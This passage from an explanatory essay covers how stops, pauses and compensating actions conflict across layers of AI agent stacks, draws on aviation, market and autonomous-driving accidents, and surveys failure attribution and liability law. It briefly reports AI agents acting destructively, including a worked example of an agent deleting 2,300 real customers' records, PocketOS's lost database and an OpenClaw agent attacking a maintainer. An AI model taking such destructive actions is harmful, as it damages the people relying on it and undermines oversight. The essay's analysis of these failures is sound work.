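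Mistakes add up quickly if a developer puts several questions in a loop within one step. Resuming after the first answer repeats one round of the loop, resuming after the second repeats two, and resuming after the third repeats three, for a total of six repeated rounds. When one agent runs inside another, a pause in the inner agent also restarts the outer agent's current step, so the outer agent's developer needs to know about pauses in the inner agent, which someone else may have written.

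Restarting a step is probably simpler and more reliable than saving a program's exact position halfway through, and LangChain documents the consequences clearly. But developers must remember to divide their code. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu complains that dividing steps for this reason feels like ceremony forced by the software. Setu's team had found an internal marker that shows when a step is resuming, but the same marker appears when LangGraph retries a failed step, so code that relied on it could treat a retry as an approval.

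LangChain's advice on approvals also applies to stops. After a long pause, an agent should recheck prices, stock and rules before it makes a lasting change, because these may have changed. If approval happens in another system, the agent should look up the existing job there rather than submit a new one. A clean-up program that followed this advice would check the charge with the payment company before sending any money, although the company could still reverse the charge later.

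### Sagas and compensating actions

Database engineers faced a related problem. A normal database transaction takes effect completely or not at all, and the database keeps other users away from the affected records until the transaction ends. This works badly for a job that takes hours. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions, each paired with a compensating action.

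For the clinic's order, the agent might charge the card (T₁), reserve the stock (T₂) and book a courier (T₃). The corresponding compensations are to refund the charge (C₁) and to release the stock (C₂). If the courier booking fails, the saga runs the compensations in reverse:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

The clinic has its money back and the shop can sell the stock to someone else. But the original state is not fully restored, because the clinic's card statement shows two entries, and another customer may have gone elsewhere while the stock was unavailable. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted such traces to avoid locking everything for hours.

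Sagas suit agents well, since most of what an agent does outside its own computer cannot simply disappear. But the method needs a single record of which steps have happened and which compensations have already run. In a layered stack, the framework, the shop and the payment company may each keep their own. If the framework runs the saga above and the payment company also reverses the charge, the sequence becomes

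T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, C₁,

and the shop's balance is 500 − 500 − 500 = −500 euros. Each record can be accurate and still lead to the double refund, because none of them covers what the others did.

A good safeguard is to make compensations *idempotent*, so that running them twice has the same result as running them once. "Make sure that charge 8841 has been refunded" is idempotent, unlike "Send the clinic 500 euros", as long as whoever receives the instruction checks a record that includes every refund. All layers would have to use the charge's number and send the refund through the same service. This prevents double reversals, but a compensation can still fail because another layer has revoked the credential it needs. Garcia-Molina and Salem already recognised that a person may have to step in when a compensation fails.

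In 2025, Edward Chang and Longling Geng tested these ideas on language-model agents with SagaLLM, which adds compensating actions, a lasting record of progress and independent checks to a group of planning agents. In their tests, models working alone often broke constraints that linked different parts of a plan or failed to recover from disruptions, and SagaLLM did better. Because the additions were tested together, the results do not show how much compensation contributed.

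Stratus, which Yinfang Chen and colleagues also presented in 2025, uses agents to repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair makes matters worse, Stratus undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Its safety argument depends on only one agent changing the system at a time and on every undo working. These assumptions are reasonable within one company's software, but they rule out the collisions discussed here. Neither study measured how often separate owners undo the same act or block each other's repairs.

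The evidence that these collisions matter for agents comes mainly from specifications, software documentation and worked examples. The protocol rules and LangChain's documentation establish that an action can continue after a stop or run twice, but they report no actual loss, and Setu describes only an inconvenience. PocketOS came close to one form of collision, because the host recovered the original database after the founder had already put an old backup into use. Someone presumably had to combine the two versions, since using either alone would have lost bookings.

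## Deciding whose stop prevails

Several industries have had to decide, usually after an accident, which of two safety measures takes precedence. Investigators and the companies involved have published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which designers of agent stacks can draw on.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart. Most airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS as a last resort. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

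*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs events near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
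| 43 | The controller in Zurich orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's crew begins its descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people die |

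The Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU concludes that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would probably have flown apart.

The controller did not know about the TCAS orders. He was working alone at two workstations, and the Boeing crew's report came at the same time as a call from a third aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger but could not reach Zurich by telephone, partly because technicians had switched off its main telephone system for maintenance.

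The written rules did not settle whether the crew should follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. One international document left the choice to the pilots' judgement. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

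In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the present rule published by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, requires this unless it would endanger the aircraft. It also forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Giving TCAS precedence is reasonable because it sends both aircraft coordinated instructions based on current measurements. The Zurich controller's radar screen could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision.

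Under the same rule, once an aircraft follows TCAS instead of the controller's instructions, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft affected. That responsibility resumes only when the controller acknowledges that the crew has returned to the earlier instructions, or when the crew accepts new ones. *RA3235 Issue 3*, a British military regulation, explains that controllers might otherwise unknowingly contradict TCAS.

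This arrangement still works if a message goes missing. A controller who hasn't heard about the TCAS order may issue a conflicting one, but the crew will know to ignore it. Telling controllers about the order automatically, as BFU recommended in 2004, should help too. A 2014 trial found this feasible but reached no firm conclusion about the effect on safety, according to SESAR JU's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink*.

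### Separate pauses in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Many exchanges trade the same shares, and at the time each had its own way of dealing with sudden falls. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, to give buyers time to arrive. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, no other exchange used these slowdowns.

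Minutes of a meeting held by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the US securities and futures regulators, record an increase in NYSE slowdowns on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. They also record declarations of "self-help", which allow one exchange to bypass another that is not responding promptly. A seller who met a slowdown on the NYSE could therefore try to sell elsewhere, where there might be even fewer buyers. *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011) reports that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the wider market had begun to recover. All three triggered NYSE slowdowns, and Procter & Gamble fell from around $60 earlier in the day to a low of $39.37.

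A pause on a Chicago exchange went better. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically stopped trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then stabilised and recovered, even though the program behind the largest sale kept selling until 2:51. The E-Mini trades on only one exchange, so nobody could sell it elsewhere during the pause.

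The comparison is suggestive, but the two markets differed in other ways. In their preliminary findings, the regulators only hypothesized that the NYSE slowdowns had caused harm, though the SEC's chair said that differing rules across exchanges had made the disruption worse.

American exchanges introduced common pauses for individual shares later in 2010. In 2012 the SEC approved a fuller scheme, Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for many large companies, and no exchange may trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which all the others must observe.

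How long a pause should last is harder to settle. A committee advising the two regulators thought Chicago's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### The brakes that went off with Uber's system on

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board reports two reasons. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, so the companies expected them to interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to decide which order took priority if both systems ordered the car to brake.

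Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and later as a bicycle. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, the system then held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator behind the wheel. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

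With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard when that would only make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Switching off Volvo's automatic braking had removed the conflict between the two systems, but nobody had given Uber's system all the functions of Volvo's. In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on one person to notice the danger and react. A few months earlier, it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had mostly recorded events, so this change may have mattered less than the loss of Volvo's automatic braking.

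Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its own system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the system could protect pedestrians.

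By December 2018, Uber had moved its radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. Both systems now stayed on. Uber also stopped suppressing braking and put a second person in the car again, this time to watch the road too.

An operator can easily make Uber's mistake. Suppose the medical-supplies shop asks the database host to exempt its account from the abuse filter that blocked its restoration. The restoration will then go through, but so will the agent's next burst of deletions. Before switching off a safeguard to end a conflict, the shop should list everything the safeguard did and make someone responsible for each function. Often it will be easier to keep both systems and decide which takes priority, as Uber and Volvo eventually did.

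### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

Less than a month after PocketOS lost its database, its host, Railway, lost access to its own supplier, Google Cloud. An automated process at Google Cloud suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026, with no AI agent involved. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the outage from Railway's side.

| Time (UTC) | What Railway got back |
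| --- | --- |
| 22:29 | Access to its account, with every machine still stopped |
| 23:54 | The last of its disks |
| 01:38 | Networking, so visitors could reach customers' programs again |
| 02:55 | The dashboard |
| 04:00 | Confirmation that the API, dashboard and logins were working |
| 06:14 | Enough of the remaining services to move to monitoring |

Railway says the suspension began at 22:20, which would mean access returned within nine minutes. The suspension may have begun slightly earlier, because Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10. Either way, lifting it took a small part of the outage, which lasted about eight hours.

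Recovery was slow because restoring access to the account did not restart what the suspension had stopped. Disks, machines and networking each had to be recovered separately before Railway's own services could resume. Railway then held back its customers' software updates so that the backlog would not overwhelm its systems. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to learn whether Google had caused part of the networking delay.

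Google's suspension did not stop the programs that many Railway customers ran on Amazon's cloud or on Railway's own machines. But the servers that direct visitors to those programs got their list of routes from a service hosted on Google Cloud. The servers used a stored copy until its entries began to expire at 22:35, and visitors then received "not found" errors. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* adds that customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because both the dashboard and the API were down.

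GitHub, which Railway uses for logins and for fetching customers' code, made the recovery harder. The outage had cleared Railway's stored data, so Railway's systems sent GitHub a burst of repeated requests. At 02:47 GitHub began to limit them, which blocked some logins and builds. The limit was a reasonable way for GitHub to protect itself, but it was also a second stop, imposed during the repair by a company that had nothing to do with the first. It probably added little to the total downtime, since logins and builds were working again by about 04:00.

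The companies' accounts differ on whether Google gave any warning. Railway says Google contacted no customers beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway runs other people's programs, so abuse by one of its customers could have made Railway look suspicious, though neither company has said this happened. InfoQ found no public explanation from Google.

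Railway is now spreading its routing and databases across several suppliers and plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup. This is sensible, because a customer can rarely dictate when a large supplier may suspend it, but it protects only Railway. Other companies that host many customers on one Google account remain exposed unless Google gives them time to respond or suspends only the part of the account that looks abusive. None of these sources mentions such a change.

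### Four rules and a half-finished payment

Suppose the shop's agent pays a wholesaler's invoice of 900 euros. The payment company takes the money from the shop's account at 3:00 p.m. and will pass it on at 3:10. The wholesaler will deliver tomorrow only if it has the money by 5 p.m. At 3:02 the employee suspects that the shop has already paid this invoice and presses stop. The framework then requests a refund. The payment company's fraud filter flags a refund request so soon after a payment as suspicious and moves to freeze the account.

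Each of the rules below settles this conflict, but the results differ depending on whether the employee was right.

| Rule | If the invoice is genuine | If the shop has already paid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strictest stop wins | The freeze holds the money, and the delivery doesn't come | The freeze also blocks the refund |
| The layer nearest the harm wins | The payment company may return a valid payment | The payment company may pass on a payment that looks normal |
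| One coordinator decides | The wholesaler gets its money, even if the shop answers late | The shop gets its money back only if it answers by 3:10 |
| Any layer may pause, only one may reverse | The shop releases the payment before 5 p.m. | The shop reverses the payment once |

Letting the strictest stop prevail suits an agent that is rapidly deleting records, because little further harm occurs once the deletion is halted. It suits a half-finished payment less well, because nobody can use the money while the payment is halted. The rule also needs a scale of strictness, which may not exist, as with the conflicting instructions to "climb" and "descend" at Überlingen, which were equally strict.

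Aviation gives precedence to the system nearest the harm. This is justified for TCAS because it measures the distance between the aircraft, which is what matters. However, the party closest to an action can't always tell whether it is a mistake. The payment company knows where the 900 euros are, but only the shop's books show whether somebody has already paid the invoice.

A single coordinator avoids contradictory decisions, as when the listing exchange declares a pause for everyone. The shop is the natural coordinator because it has the books. But if nobody else may stop the payment, the wholesaler receives the money at 3:10 even if the shop hasn't looked at the invoice.

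The fourth rule preserves the shop's authority and gives it time. It works because several layers can safely pause the same payment, but if two layers each reversed it, the payment would be refunded twice, as happened with the clinic's order.

This makes the fourth rule the best default for agents, although nobody seems to have tested it on working ones, and the case for it relies on worked examples and accidents in other industries. The rule has two weaknesses. A layer may pause too readily, as Google's sweep did, if the delay burdens someone else. Some actions also cannot be paused safely, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its crew asks for advice.

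When no pause is possible, the layers need a fixed order of precedence for the last few seconds, after which the usual arrangement resumes. In aviation, the controller normally coordinates aircraft, but TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, overrides the controller when a collision is close. The controller takes over again once the danger has passed.

### What each stop must specify

A stop needs a stated scope, so that everyone knows what it halts and what it leaves running. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, calls the section that a stop halts its *span of control*. The span is normally the whole machine, but a designer may divide a large installation into sections if stopping everything would create new dangers or needless disruption. Workers must then be able to tell which section each button covers, and stopping one section must not create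 a hazard in another.

By this standard, the stop button in many agent products is poorly marked, because the employee cannot tell whether it covers the current run, commands already in the host's queue, or work the agent has passed to another agent. Google's suspension also covered programs on Amazon's machines, though probably nobody at Google knew this. The comparison is limited because a machine's designer can draw the sections on one plan, while the shop has to piece them together from several suppliers' documentation.

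Two other rules for machines also suit agents. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately that it is safe to continue. Likewise, an agent's scheduling program should not restart the agent just because a stop has been lifted. An emergency stop may also keep the power on until the machine has braked, if cutting it at once would be dangerous. For the payment, this means blocking the agent's access while leaving the shop a separate credential for the refund.

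The layers also need to acknowledge each other's messages. The Boeing's crew reported its descent, but the controller never took in the message. If the payment company notifies the shop that it has paused the payment, the company should stay responsible for the money until somebody at the shop confirms taking over. An automatic receipt is not enough, because it may show only that the notice arrived, like a protocol's reply to a cancellation.

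Every pause, release and refund should carry the payment's number, for the same reason as the clinic's refund. The shop should also number its decisions. Suppose it sends decision 1, to release the money, then finds the earlier payment in its books and sends decision 2, to refund the money. If a network delay makes decision 2 arrive first, the payment company can carry it out and ignore decision 1 when it arrives. Without numbered decisions, the company might refund the shop and then pay the wholesaler.

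Finally, each pause needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit expires. The shop's owner might have until 4:00 to check the books and the bookkeeper until 4:30, after which the payment company acts on a default instruction. The limits have to fit within the time available, which was only 1.2 seconds when Uber's system spent one second waiting.

The right default depends on which mistake costs more. Let p be the probability that the invoice is a duplicate. If the default is to pay, the expected loss is p times the cost of recovering a double payment. If the default is to refund, it is 1 − p times the cost of a missed delivery. Suppose recovering the money from a familiar wholesaler takes 30 euros of staff time, and a missed delivery costs 200 euros. Paying is better when

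30p < 200(1 − p),

which means when p is below 200/230, or about 87%. If the recipient is a stranger who would keep the money, a double payment costs 900 euros. Paying is then better only when p is below 200/1,100, or about 18%. So a shop might reasonably instruct the payment company to pay known suppliers by default and to refund everyone else.

### If the coordinator fails

If a coordinator breaks down, nobody may be able to release or refund anything. Railway's outage shows how serious such a failure can be. The company had spread its routing service over several Google data centres and tested it against the loss of individual machines, but every copy depended on one account, so suspending that account disabled them all.

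Railway's remedy for its databases is a *quorum*. Several copies run with different suppliers, and the system continues as long as more than half of them can communicate. Suppose there are three copies, each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The system stops only when at least two are down at once, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03% of the time instead of 1%. Requiring a majority also prevents two rival coordinators. If the network splits, at most one side can contain two of the three copies, so only that side can make decisions.

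Few small shops will run anything so elaborate, but under the fourth rule they hardly need to. If the shop's coordinator fails, a refund is delayed, but other layers can still pause a runaway agent and the payment company still has its default instruction. A deputy with a higher range of decision numbers can take over, and the payment company will ignore any old orders that arrive late from the first coordinator.

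Extra copies do not help when the coordinator is working but mistaken. The controller at Überlingen gave a clear order that was wrong only because of something he didn't know. Likewise, three copies of the shop's bookkeeping program would all approve a duplicate invoice if nobody had entered the first payment. For large or unusual amounts, the shop could ask the wholesaler which payments it has received.

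The shop also cannot let its coordinator overrule every other layer. A payment company may have a legal duty to freeze money it suspects is criminal, and the law may forbid it to tell the customer why. The shop's plan therefore has to allow for a freeze that nobody will explain or lift on request, for instance by keeping enough money at a second bank to pay the wholesaler before 5 p.m.

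## Finding the layer that failed and making it answer

The medical-supplies shop's agent deleted the records of 2,300 real customers. Suppose one of them has diabetes, and the nightly program cancels her order for glucose test strips. Without them she misjudges her insulin dose and ends up in hospital, which costs her 100,000 euros in bills and lost earnings. She knows only the shop, and the shop may blame its suppliers. To recover the money, she needs evidence of what happened in the agent stack and a legal rule that makes the company behind at least one layer pay.

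### Records that do not join up

Every layer usually keeps some record of the agent's work, but none has the whole story.

| Layer | What it typically records | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The text sent to the model and its replies, often for a limited time | Whether anyone ran the command |
| Framework author | Tool calls, approvals and results, though the shop holds these if it runs its own copy of the harness | What the host did before it answered |
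| Database host | Commands, credentials and times | The employee's request, and often whether an AI model wrote the command |
| Shop | The agent's settings and the nightly program's log | Whatever the suppliers don't pass on |
| Employee | The conversation on her screen | The command, unless the software displayed it |

Joining these records can be harder than obtaining them. Suppose the harness logs a deletion at 4:00:03 p.m. as "call 17". The host logs two deletions, at 4:00:02 and 4:00:05, under a credential that the shop's stock program also uses. The host never received the call number, and the two clocks may differ by a few seconds, so nobody can be sure which deletion came from the agent. Companies design logs mainly to repair their own products, and a log that helps people explain a failure across several companies could also help someone sue them.

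OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats that would help. A *trace* covers everything that follows from one request. It consists of *spans*, each of which records one operation, along with the trace's number, the span's own number and the number of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for calling a model, invoking an agent and running a tool. If the harness sends the trace number with the deletion and the host stores it, an investigator can match the two records even if their clocks disagree.

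The conventions were still in development in 2025, and by default they leave out prompts and the details of tool calls, which may contain private data. A default trace might show that a deletion tool ran for two seconds, but not that its command matched every record with "test" in the notes. For security reasons, a host may also replace incoming trace numbers with its own, which breaks the chain unless it logs both. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces. If the model developer, the harness and the host each independently keep a random 10%, the chance that all three keep a particular trace is one in a thousand. A shared flag that marks a trace for keeping solves this if every company respects it.

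A trace number links events but doesn't prove who caused them, because anyone can copy it. An agent identifier would show which agent sent a command, who operates it and what it may do, ideally with a cryptographic signature that others can't forge. An identifier might have helped the maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked find the agent's operator sooner. Identifiers could also help prevent damage, because hosts could recognize commands from agents and delay bulk deletions.

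American legislators have proposed steps in this direction. A one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents make their authorisation clear to the services they use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill, called the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, by the law professor Goodman (2026), explains that the June draft would require a user's authorisation to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. But the draft's access rules cover platforms with at least 50 million American customers, which leaves out most database hosts. A House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks and find out who is behind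 them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

### Naming the faulty step

A complete log may contain hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who and When benchmark, built from failed runs of 127 teams of AI agents. For each failure, human annotators recorded which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have let the task succeed.

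The study compared three ways for a model to search the log. The model can read the whole log and name the agent and step at fault, go through the steps in order and stop at the first mistake it sees, or repeatedly judge which half of the log contains the mistake and discard the other half.

The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step.

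Mistakes are harder to find in long logs because the model has to make more judgments, and each one can be wrong. A model that searches a 64-step log by repeatedly halving it needs six rounds, so if it chooses the correct half 90% of the time, it finds the right step in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of cases. A model that reads the steps in order and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a 38% chance of reaching a mistake at step 20, since it must first pass 19 sound steps.

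Later in 2025, Alva West and colleagues presented A2P, a method in which a model simulates correcting a step and predicts whether the task would then have succeeded. It identified the step that caused the failure in 47% of the runs from automatically generated teams and 29% of those from a more complex, hand-built team. Developers have since released better models than the ones tested, so current models may well do better. The 2025 results are accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but far too unreliable to decide who should pay.

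A perfect score would not settle that question either. In the shop's log, the decisive error is the model's command, because a narrower command would have spared the real customers. The host's failure to limit deletions does not appear there, because the log records only steps that were taken. The benchmark's agents also belong to a single team, whereas the layers of the shop's stack belong to different companies. To learn who neglected what, an investigator has to compare the log with a list of duties, such as the shop's responsibility matrix.

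### What the customer would have to prove

In a *negligence* claim, the customer must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

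Whether the database host is careless to leave out an undo period depends on counting everyone the period would protect. Suppose it would cost the host 40,000 euros a year. Without it, mistaken deletions would lead to an injury at one in 1,000 of the host's customers each year, and each injury would cause a loss of 100,000 euros. For the medical-supplies shop alone, the expected loss is 100 euros a year, which would hardly justify the expense. Across the host's 2,000 shops, it is 200,000 euros a year, so leaving out the undo period looks careless.

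The customer's physical injury helps her case. Courts in many countries would be reluctant to make the shop's suppliers compensate her for a purely financial loss, such as having to pay more for strips elsewhere.

Under *product liability*, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The makers of defective components can also be liable, and the layers of an agent stack are often components of a larger product. American courts are only beginning to apply these rules to AI. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, a Florida court let product liability claims proceed. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied underlying technology while knowing the risks, as Hilbert recounts in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). *Hawley, Durbin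 Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a bill that would settle by statute that AI systems are products.

The table applies both rules to the customer's injury, using the European Union's version of product liability.

| Layer | Negligence | EU product liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Weak claim, as she asked for an ordinary clean-up | None, as she made no product |
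| Shop | Strong claim, as it gave the agent a broad credential and left the nightly program running | Possible, if it counts as the maker of an agent it assembled for its own use |
| Database host | Plausible, if the court finds that it owed care to its clients' customers | Possible, if its service counts as a defective part of the agent |
| Framework author | Plausible, as the harness allowed bulk deletions by default | Possible, unless it supplied the software outside any commercial activity |
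| Model developer | Plausible but hard to prove, as the customer can't see how it trained the model | Possible, as the maker of a component |

The law can also hold someone liable for the acts of others. The shop would usually be liable for a mistake its employee made at work. Dickinson Wright explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The shop therefore can't argue that its AI agent exceeded its authority the way an employee might. The shop isn't automatically liable for its suppliers' carelessness, because they are independent companies.

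In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. A federal court in California applied agency law and let his case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. If other courts accept this theory, an injured person could sometimes hold a supplier liable for work it did for its customer.

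### Dividing the loss

Several defendants may be liable for the same injury. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the shop, 20% to the model developer, and 15% each to the host and the framework author. If each owes only its own share, the customer has to collect from all four to recover her full loss. If the shop is bankrupt, she receives 50,000 euros from the others and bears the remaining 50,000 herself.

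Under *joint and several liability*, she can demand the full 100,000 euros from any one of the defendants, who then divide the cost among themselves. If she collects everything from the host and the shop is bankrupt, a court may divide the shop's half among the other three in proportion to their fault. The host would then end up paying 30,000 euros, the framework author 30,000 and the model developer 40,000.

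Under joint liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove each defendant's share of the fault, but she still has to prove that at least one defendant is liable. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as hospital bills and lost earnings. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out at least the plainest form of the excuse that Helen Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat.

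But the law leaves most of the many hands problem unsolved. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The shop couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that the host should have had an undo period. AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the diabetic customer would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The database host didn't develop, modify or use the AI, so it seems to fall outside the law's wording.

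LASST, a nonprofit suing OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, argues that the company can't avoid the consequences of unsafe conduct by saying "an AI did it". According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI is contesting the suit and cites its technical report on the incident, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model. None of these arguments relies on the AI having acted autonomously, which suggests that barring the autonomy defence may decide few cases on its own.

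### The revised European product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including software that customers use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds that software into a product can still be liable for defects the software causes.

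A component maker is liable if its defective component made the whole product defective and the product's maker controlled the integration. A component can be a *related service*, a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. An agent that cleans up records can't work without the database. The database host's service might therefore count as a component if the shop is considered the agent's maker, because the shop connected the two. If the framework author is considered the maker, the claim against the host is weaker, since the author may never have heard of the host. Courts haven't yet decided cases like this.

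The directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that one is likely. The company may then try to disprove it. These rules make it riskier for a company at any layer to keep poor records. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may not have them when someone sues.

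Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. PocketOS therefore couldn't have used it to recover the loss of its database, but the diabetic customer could claim for her injury. A maker can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for a novel failure, but could hardly use it for a deletion that matches too many records.

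### Duties along the AI Act's value chain

The AI Act regulates conduct in advance, but it also matters in a lawsuit. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product was defective if it did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. It would therefore help the customer to show that one of the layers broke such a rule.

The Act may not help her much with the shop's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use belongs to one of eight listed areas, such as access to education. An agent that tidies a shop's customer records probably meets neither condition.

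The Act requires the model developer to document its model, the provider of a high-risk system to design, test and document the system so that the deployer can oversee it, and the deployer to monitor it. A company can also change roles. If the shop turned a general-purpose agent into a tool for screening job applicants, it could become a provider, with a provider's duties.

The Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its tool suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The main argument that outside tool providers escape the Act is that it doesn't directly require a database host to delay deletions or keep a backup. Most tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement. The requirement also works poorly for agents when the deployer adds a new tool later, because the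 provider may not know that the tool exists.

The argument is right about the AI Act, but such companies are still subject to other EU law. Customer records are personal data, so the host has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation. It must protect the records against accidental loss and tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. People harmed by a violation can claim compensation from the host if it broke its own obligations. These rules cover the deletion of customer records better than a mistaken payment or a cancelled delivery.

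### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking. The existing federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright notes is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into other people's systems.

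MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers. Operators would face liability if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

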